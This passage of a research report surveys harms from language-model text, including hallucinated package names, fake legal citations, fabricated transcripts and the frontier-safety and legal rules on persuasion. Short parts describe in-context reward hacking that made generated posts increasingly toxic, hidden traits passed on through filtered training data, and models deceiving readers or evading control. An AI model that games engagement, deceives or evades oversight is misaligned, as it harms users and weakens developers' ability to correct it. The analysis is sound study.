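In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, used this law to complain to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. As far as anyone knows, only Holmen read the story, and he knew it was false, so a defamation claim like Walters's would probably have failed. He was frightened that someone else might read the same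 thing and believe it.

noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. It argued that a small disclaimer cannot excuse a breach of the duty to be accurate. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the false story about Holmen, but noyb objected that the information might remain inside the model.

Legal rules on correction fit a database, where a clerk can find the wrong entry and change it. A model may contain no entry calling Holmen a murderer, only weights that sometimes produce that sentence. In an earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had reportedly said that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. The unlearning methods described earlier do not yet solve this problem, because they often hide information without erasing it. An authority could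 still require the company to show that the false answer has become very rare, which the company can measure, though this would be a weaker form of correction than the law seems intended to provide.

### Whether a reputation recovers

The continued influence effect suggests that some of the damage will remain even among readers who see a retraction. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) tested this for reputations. Participants read a damaging false claim about a politician, and some immediately read a correction. Those who fully accepted the correction still rated the politician lower than people who had never seen the claim.

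Thorson proposed two explanations. The accusation may leave a bad feeling that the correction is too weak to remove. Or people may reason that even if this charge was false, someone who attracts such charges has probably done something else wrong. That reasoning is particularly unfair to people falsely accused by a chatbot, since a model can produce an accusation against someone nobody suspected.

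Psychologists have also found full recovery. In *Do False Allegations Persist?* (2020), Ecker and Rodricks report that a retracted allegation about a person no longer affected participants' stated impressions of him. The two results do not necessarily conflict. Voters have far more reason to hold on to a low opinion of a politician than of a stranger. People may also report a fair opinion of someone and still prefer to deal with someone else. That preference would be enough for Wolf River to lose the contract.

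## Text that software, other models and officials act on

A model needs no tools for its text to have effects downstream. A program may run the text, another model may learn from it, or an official may sign it, often as a matter of routine. By contrast, a homeowner who reads that a solar company is a fraud can still decide whether to hire it. Whether anyone can undo the effects of downstream use depends largely on who could have checked the text along the way and whether they did.

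### Package names that do not exist

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload a package to either registry. When a programmer asks a chatbot for help, the answer often includes a command to install a package, and sometimes that package doesn't exist.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name software packages that don't exist. They took about half their questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help, and had a model write the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models answered in Python and 14 also answered in JavaScript, which gave 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected package names from the install commands, then asked each model which packages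 its code needed and which ones the task called for. They compared every name with lists of packages that existed in January 2024.

The models named software packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 cases (19.7%) the package did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for models that anyone can download. The researchers took 500 of the questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same invented name appeared every time in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. The recurring names are more dangerous because an attacker can register one and wait for people to install it.

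Newer models invent packages about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and the one downloadable model did no worse than the rest. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Depending on the model, 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. If errors were independent, a programmer who asked 50 such questions would have a 66% to 82% chance of getting at least one.

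### What happens when someone installs one

An install command looks up the package name in a registry. If nobody has registered that name, the software detects this by itself within seconds and the install fails with an error message, so there is nothing to undo.

This protection fails once somebody registers the name, because the lookup only checks that a package exists. The package's code can run during installation, before the programmer looks at it. Removing the package afterwards doesn't bring back files it has copied, although the programmer can change any passwords it may have stolen.

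So far, few package names invented by models have become real packages. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 such names about six months after the models produced them. At least one of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. The models also still recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware, even after the registries had removed it.

In two cases, a researcher registered the invented package name before an attacker did. Bar Lanyado noticed that several models kept inventing a package called huggingface-cli, and in December 2023 he uploaded a harmless one under that name. Programmers downloaded it thousands of times, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). Alibaba's installation instructions for one of its projects told people to install huggingface-cli, although the real tool's instructions show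 that it comes from a different package.

The other case began in October 2025, when someone added 47 instruction files for AI agents to a public code collection. A model had written the files, and apparently nobody had reviewed them. Two of them told agents to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist, though its name sounds like a blend of two real ones. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how people copied the files into 237 collections and translated them into Japanese. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the package name in January 2026. His empty package had one to four downloads a day, which he believes came from agents following the instructions.

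He controlled the name that all 237 copies pointed to, so he could make them harmless at once without having to find them or persuade anyone to edit them. This is one of the clearest examples of successful correction in any of the routes to harm, but it worked only because he registered the name before anyone else did.

*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes that developers catch the error earlier, by monitoring package names while the model is still writing them. Checking names against the full registry would let through any package an attacker had registered, a problem Spracklen and colleagues point out for simple lookups. Somebody would still have to decide which packages to trust.

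### Models trained on the output of models

Text can also affect future software. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so new models learn partly from text that older ones wrote or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained such text. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the best connected, such as the Internet Archive.

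Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when this continues for many generations. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and each model trains only on 10,000 documents that the previous model wrote. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

In the simplest version of the theory, if a fact is missing from the text one model generates, the next model trained on that text never learns it and cannot pass it on to later models. Rare things disappear first, and eventually every document is the same. Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse and describe the resulting defects as irreversible.

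Researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The later models predicted real text less well and sometimes produced text that the original model never would have. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

Later researchers have objected that developers don't throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if model-written text is added to the real text instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that others have argued this only delays collapse. The dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in the research, so two groups could look at the same graph and disagree about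 whether collapse had happened. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic but take the loss of rare cases seriously.

Model-written text can be useful for training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of training text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third web text rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on textbooks written by a model gave clearly worse results. The study covered only one generation of training, so errors could not build up over several.

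The loss is therefore irreversible only if nobody has kept the original text. A developer with an archive of the web from before 2022 can restore whatever later models have lost, but the archive contains nothing about events since then. If a false story about 2026 spreads through model-written pages, the developer needs another source to recognise that it is false, and for an obscure event there may not be one.

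### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Filtering training data works only if the filter can detect what is wrong with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an experiment in which the data seemed to contain nothing for a filter to detect. They instructed a model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued lists of numbers, and then trained a second model on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment and notes that the second model sometimes picked up the trait, answering "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when someone asked about its favourite animal.

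People could have read every line of that training data without finding a reason to object. To find the problem, they would have had to test the second model. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the two models were built from different base models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, the problem is narrower than it first appeared.

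A developer who notices an unwanted trait in the second model can discard it and train another. As with dangerous knowledge, this is no longer possible once the developer has published the weights.

### Outputs that change later inputs

A model's text can influence what the same model writes later, even without new training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes Twitter posts to increase engagement, using its earlier posts and their results to write new ones. In a simulation, the posts became more engaging over several rounds but also more toxic, which nobody had asked for.

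A person approving the posts one at a time might not have noticed the change, because each post only had to be a little harsher than the one before. Checking for this kind of harm means comparing the latest text with the first.

Feedback can also make a false statement come true. Suppose a search summary wrongly describes a healthy company as being in financial trouble. Customers leave, sales fall and a newspaper reports the decline. The next summary can accurately cite the newspaper. Somebody could have corrected the claim before the customers left, but afterwards there is no false statement to retract. The bank forecast discussed earlier works in the same way, except that the prediction was accurate from the beginning.

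### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a judge who accepts a citation may base a ruling on it. In 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. These details come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains.

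The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company blog Vaquill. It had listed 1,455 in mid-May, so it grew by about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older cases found later. In a 2025 analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found that most of the American filings came from people without a lawyer.

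The database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it cannot show how many such errors went undetected. Courts are still better placed than most readers to catch false text, because decisions are public, anyone can look up a citation, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do so.

When someone catches a fake decision in time, the court can ignore it. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). In one case from that report, the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a course, but granted part of his motion.

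An error can also harm people who didn't make it. A New York judge warned that invented citations waste the opposing side's time and money. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in another New York case ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had also imposed case-terminating sanctions, which decide a case because of misconduct instead of its merits, so a client can lose a good claim because of a text she never saw.

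Invented material is more alarming in a criminal case. New Mexico's highest court sanctioned a lawyer whose filing in a murder appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The court could detect the fabrication because trial testimony is recorded.

Sometimes a judge acts on the text before anyone checks it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge relied on two nonexistent decisions in an order refusing to reopen a divorce case. The wife appealed, and the Court of Appeals looked up the decisions, found that they did not exist, suspected that AI had been used and cancelled the order. A person who could not afford to appeal would have been left with the original order.

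An author who is told about an error may not fully correct it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing were invented. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use it. Checking what a case decided requires reading it, which takes longer than the minute needed to confirm that it exists.

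Specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer still gave invented or false answers 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Medical transcripts without a recording

Many doctors now use software that records a consultation and turns it into text for the patient's file. Some of this software is based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on recorded speech, including speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these invented passages harmful, for example because they added violence. Invented passages were more common when speakers paused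 for longer, so patients who find it hard to speak may be at greater risk.

These rates are for raw transcripts from 2023, and a doctor may correct a transcript before signing the note. The doctor can check it best because she was in the room, but her memory fades and other patients are waiting. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said* (Associated Press, October 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Nabla deleted the original audio for what it called data safety reasons.

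Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy but removes the only independent record of the conversation. If a nurse finds an unfamiliar drug in the file two months later, nobody can check whether the doctor mentioned it. The hospital can still ask the patient or test her blood, but some errors, such as an invented symptom, may be impossible to distinguish from what the patient said. The company could allow more time to correct errors by keeping recordings for a few weeks, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

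### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

In the best-documented case of officials acting on a chatbot's text, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth more than $100 million, in April 2025. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history and literature. According to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), people working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had used ChatGPT to pick out grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT also gave a rationale for its classifications.

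DOGE's staff could have compared those rationales with the grant applications. Judge Colleen McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that they had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense, the Miami Herald reported. At five minutes each, one person would have needed only about 117 hours, or three working weeks, to check 1,400 cancelled grants.

Scholarly associations and writers sued over the cancelled grants. The government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Judge McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to PBS. Under her reasoning, an official who adopts a text is responsible for it, which gives officials a reason to read what they sign. But faulty checking was only part of the case. She held the cancellations unconstitutional, so even a careful official who applied the same criteria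 by hand could have broken the law.

McMahon blocked the terminations in July 2025 while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. On 7 May 2026 she ordered the government to reinstate every grant, as the Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced. She also barred it from terminating the grants again or spending the money on anything else. The Free Speech Center reported that it was unclear at the time whether the government would appeal.

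The court could undo so much because the government still controlled the money and had a list of the people it had cut off. Retractions of defamatory answers have neither advantage. Even so, 13 months passed between the cancellations and the final ruling. A historian who had planned to interview elderly witnesses in the summer of 2025 could get her grant back, but some of the witnesses might have died in the meantime.

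### How well people check under time pressure

In each of these cases, somebody had the chance to read the text before acting on it. Experiments suggest this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-written drafts of replies to patients, four of which contained errors the researchers had planted. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty reply unchanged. The doctors had the expertise to spot the errors and knew that reviewing the drafts was their job.

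The preceding study was small, used imaginary patients, and did not compare doctors who had more time with those who had less. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested time pressure directly in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, although their AI gave numbers instead of prose. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate. In 7% of cases, a wrong estimate from the AI led them to give up a correct one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. On average, the experts did better with the AI than without it.

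These results do not settle how much haste matters when someone checks a legal brief or a grant file, but there is anecdotal evidence that it matters. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a lawyer in Delaware received a brief at the last minute that contained invented citations. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken professional rules, but fined only the colleagues.

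Asking a model to check its own work is quicker than consulting outside records, and it sometimes helps. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested were more than 75% accurate at telling real package names from ones they had invented. The fourth tended to accept almost every name as real. The lawyers in the Avianca case effectively tried the same check when they asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions it had cited, and they received more invented text. A registry or a court's own records are a better check because they don't share the model's errors.

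Reviewers also see few errors if a system is usually right. In an invented example, one text in 200 contains a serious mistake and a reviewer reads 40 texts a day. Even if she catches every mistake, she will find none on about 82% of days (0.995⁴⁰), and she might understandably begin to skim. Improving the model makes each text safer, but reviewers may become more likely to miss the errors that remain.

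### Utah's prescribing pilots

A Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, with physician review decreasing in stages (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the fact, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

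A system that on its own sends prescriptions to a pharmacy is, strictly speaking, an agent, but a prescription is also a text that a pharmacist acts on. The pharmacist can catch an impossible dose but does not know whether the diagnosis is right.

For the first 100 patients, a physician can stop an error before it reaches the patient. After that, the physician can only shorten how long a patient uses the wrong treatment. That is a reasonable compromise if the harm is slow and reversible. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and most of their likely side effects, such as dryness and irritation, clear up when the patient stops using them.

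The numbers give limited reassurance about rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistake in 100 patients, the true rate p could still be as high as the solution of

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05,

which is about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a mistake, the limit falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every mistake, which the doctors in the messaging experiment did not.

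Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The AI may not start new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances, TechTarget reported. Renewing a prescription is in one way a smaller step than writing a new one for acne, because a doctor has already chosen the treatment. But a wrong renewal of a diabetes drug could do more damage before a later review found it.

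In the first five months of the Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI generally agreed with the physicians who checked it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. Agreement is also hard to interpret when the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation first. A stricter test would have some physicians decide without seeing it, then compare the answers.

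Neither pilot has yet shown what happens once routine review ends. If Nolla's weekly sample covered one prescription in ten, the physician would never see about nine in ten of the errors, and the patients affected by those errors would have to catch them on their own.

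## How current rules separate chat models from agents

Utah wrote its review rules for one narrow use of a model's text. Most AI rules are broader, and few explicitly distinguish systems that only write from those that can also act. The distinction usually arises indirectly from other criteria, such as which harms count as severe, what job the system does and how human it seems to its users.

AI companies wrote some of these rules themselves. In a frontier safety framework, a company names the dangers it will test its most advanced models for and the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

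### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

At first, OpenAI treated persuasive text as dangerous enough to hold back a model. OpenAI (2023) named persuasion as one of four risks it would track, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It graded models by comparing them with human persuaders. A medium-level model could write text about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, while a critical-level model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would not release a model that was still above medium after safeguards.

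The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A risk now has to meet five criteria to be tracked, and OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criteria they fail, so the last column below is guesswork.

| Criterion | What it requires | Where persuasion might fall short |
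|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | The path runs through many people's separate choices |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Changes in opinion are a poor guide to behaviour |
| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The deaths alleged in lawsuits happened one or two at a time |
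| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Propaganda and fraud are old |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Opinions often drift back |

The fifth criterion comes closest to assuming that someone can correct a text. But a harm can meet it by being either immediate or permanent, so a slow harm still qualifies if it is permanent. For example, if persuasion changes someone's vote, the vote stands even if their opinion later drifts back. Persuasion therefore seems unlikely to fail this criterion in every case. Severity is at least as likely to be the criterion it fails, because OpenAI set that bar far above any harm in the lawsuits over suicides. The company notes that its other safeguards cover many harms below the bar.

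OpenAI also created a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. That list includes a model's ability to work alone for long periods but not persuasion, so failing the criteria cannot fully explain why persuasion was left out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the omission unacceptable. OpenAI's other reason for leaving persuasion out was that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI relies instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

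Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected specialists' reactions to OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion through its terms of service. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named said the approach was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

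His point about testing is fair, since the framework depends on tests before release. But terms of service restrain customers who want to manipulate someone else, and do much less to protect a user whom the chatbot itself misleads.

### Weapons advice and output channels

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's framework treats advice alone as dangerous. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered, to create a known threat, which a text-only system could do. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which could also happen through text, or if it can complete the whole process through tools and equipment without human intervention. Meeting either Critical condition requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

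Elsewhere, the same document accepts a lack of tools as possible evidence that a model is safe to deploy, on the grounds that the model cannot take harmful actions without access to the necessary output channels. This is consistent with the biology threshold, which concerns a different danger. The argument about output channels applies when the model itself might cause harm. A malicious user can carry out the model's advice even if the model has no tools, so for that danger OpenAI looks at refusals, monitoring and who has access.

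The woman who asked about methotrexate fits neither case, since she means no harm and the model has no plan. OpenAI says these cases are only two of the main ways risks arise, but one wrong dose is far below its threshold for severe harm.

The argument from output channels is also weaker than it seems, because a chat window is an output channel. Critics of oracle AI warned that a model with bad goals could act by influencing the people who read its answers. OpenAI partly recognises this risk. Its definition of long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, so its framework covers persuasion when an agent uses it as a step in a larger plan.

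The cybersecurity thresholds focus more on action, since they describe models that find flaws or run attacks largely by themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level. It said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The threshold measures what a model could do once it has those tools and that access, so a company cannot avoid it by releasing the model only as a chatbot.

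### Slow harm at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still covers harmful manipulation. It sets a critical level for a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, if this could reasonably result in severe, large-scale harm. The company calls this level exploratory. It recommends the same security for such a model's weights as for those of a model that gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks.

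Google DeepMind argues against more expensive measures because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. Slowness helps only if someone notices the harm. Journalists and political opponents can see a months-long campaign of false posts, but nobody else sees months of private conversation between a chatbot and one user, so any harm may go unnoticed for much longer. The reasoning is therefore stronger for the large-scale misuse Google DeepMind has in mind than for harm to a single user.

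Google DeepMind (2026) has also tried to measure manipulation. Its experiments randomly assign people to a group without AI or to one of two kinds of AI steering, explicit and non-explicit, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. They measure both how often a model manipulates people and how well the manipulation works. These tests do not establish how much harm would follow on a national scale, but they make it harder to argue that persuasion cannot be tested before release.

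### How the law brought manipulation back

In May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document meant to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful manipulation again, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. The company says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring suits influence operations, which can show up as a pattern across many accounts, but it helps a single user in crisis only if the company can spot the danger and respond during the conversation.

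According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company also has a compliance framework, published in December 2025, that sets out how it assesses and reduces harmful manipulation and that serves California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. This framework is separate from Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July and consists largely of recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and rules for published risk reports.

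SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The law therefore covers advice about these weapons, but it covers most other harms only if the model itself acts. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

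The law's "single incident" requirement excludes much of the harm that text can cause. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year, the total would exceed the law's threshold for deaths, but no single incident would.

### Intended use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system partly by its outputs, which include content and recommendations that can influence "physical or virtual environments". A text-only chatbot therefore counts as an AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act also covers most agents but does not automatically treat them as high-risk.

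Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system's status depends on what its provider intends it for. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A text-only tool that helps a judge interpret the law can therefore be high-risk, while an agent that books holidays usually is not. This rule fits the evidence on downstream use fairly well, because a text can have serious consequences when officials rely on it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

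Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider certain factors before it adds new uses to the list, including how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome and whether a person can override the system. Both factors apply to a chatbot's recommendation as much as to an agent's action. Under the Act, outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. This is broader than this report's definition of irreversible harm, since it would include an injury from which a patient recovers fully after three weeks in hospital.

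Since February 2025, the Act has also banned some manipulative systems. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the person also makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

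Neither ban requires the system to have tools, so a companion chatbot could break either one through conversation alone. But the bans do not cover honest mistakes. A chatbot that wrongly says "once a day" has not used a manipulative technique, even if the reader dies. A regulator would also have to show what the person would otherwise have decided, and a similar question about causation makes the American lawsuits difficult.

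The rules for ordinary chatbots are lighter. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must normally disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. That exception relies on human review, which can miss errors, as it did when doctors reviewed faulty drafts and still sent them to patients. The labelling experiments also found that disclosure does little to make a message less persuasive.

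Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents fit the Act less well than chatbots do. The Act is written as if a system has clear boundaries when it is released, its risks stay fairly stable, and regulators can tell which company is responsible for what. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's data, and choose its own steps. Gardhouse and colleagues also judge the Act's approach to human oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work with little of it.

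### Speed and reversibility in the Code of Practice

Companies with the most advanced models have additional duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, offers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. Its safety chapter comes closest to separating the properties that matter for irreversible harm. The chapter's list of characteristics that can make a risk more serious has separate entries for high velocity, meaning that the harm may outpace efforts to prevent it, and for being difficult or impossible to reverse.

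The Code treats a harm's speed and its irreversibility as separate characteristics, whereas OpenAI's fifth criterion combines them. The Code's approach is more precise and accounts for harms that are slow but permanent. But these characteristics only inform a company's assessment, and the Code does not prescribe a particular safeguard for every irreversible risk.

The Code requires signatories to assess four specified risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. It defines this as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or important decision-makers, and it emphasises influence over several turns of conversation. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried because an earlier draft made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final wording still leaves out much private harm,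 such as the manipulation of a single lonely user, because it covers only manipulation aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

The Code lists tool access as one source of risk, alongside a model's capabilities and tendencies. Giving a model tools therefore raises the risk a company has to assess but does not move the model into a different legal class. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the Code with the companies' own frameworks, describes this approach as a structured process for identifying risks.

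The deadlines for reporting incidents vary with the harm. A signatory has two days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days after learning that it was involved in a death. A company would probably hear about a power failure quickly, but if someone died after a private conversation with its model, it might learn of the death only from a lawsuit.

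### Laws on companion chatbots

Several governments have regulated chatbots because of the relationships people form with them. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across multiple interactions, whether or not those systems have tools. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters.

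Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

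SB 243 covers the individual tragedies that SB 53 leaves out, and it applies during the conversation, when someone may still be able to prevent harm. But the response it requires may be too weak. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died. A reminder every three hours also seems unlikely to help a user who already has a delusion.

From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The counts will not measure how many users called the number they were given or were helped by it. A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, also requires a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, as well as regular reminders that the companion is not human.

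In draft rules published in December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a stronger intervention for services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. If a user explicitly states an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, an employee must take over the conversation and the company must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft also requires a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

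A human takeover helps when the reader is the person least able to judge the text. But employees would read extremely private messages, and some users might hide their thoughts if they feared a call to their parents. The trigger would also miss exchanges like Sewell Setzer's last one. Even so, it is the only measure described here that requires someone outside the conversation to step in before the harm occurs.

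### Singapore's framework for agents

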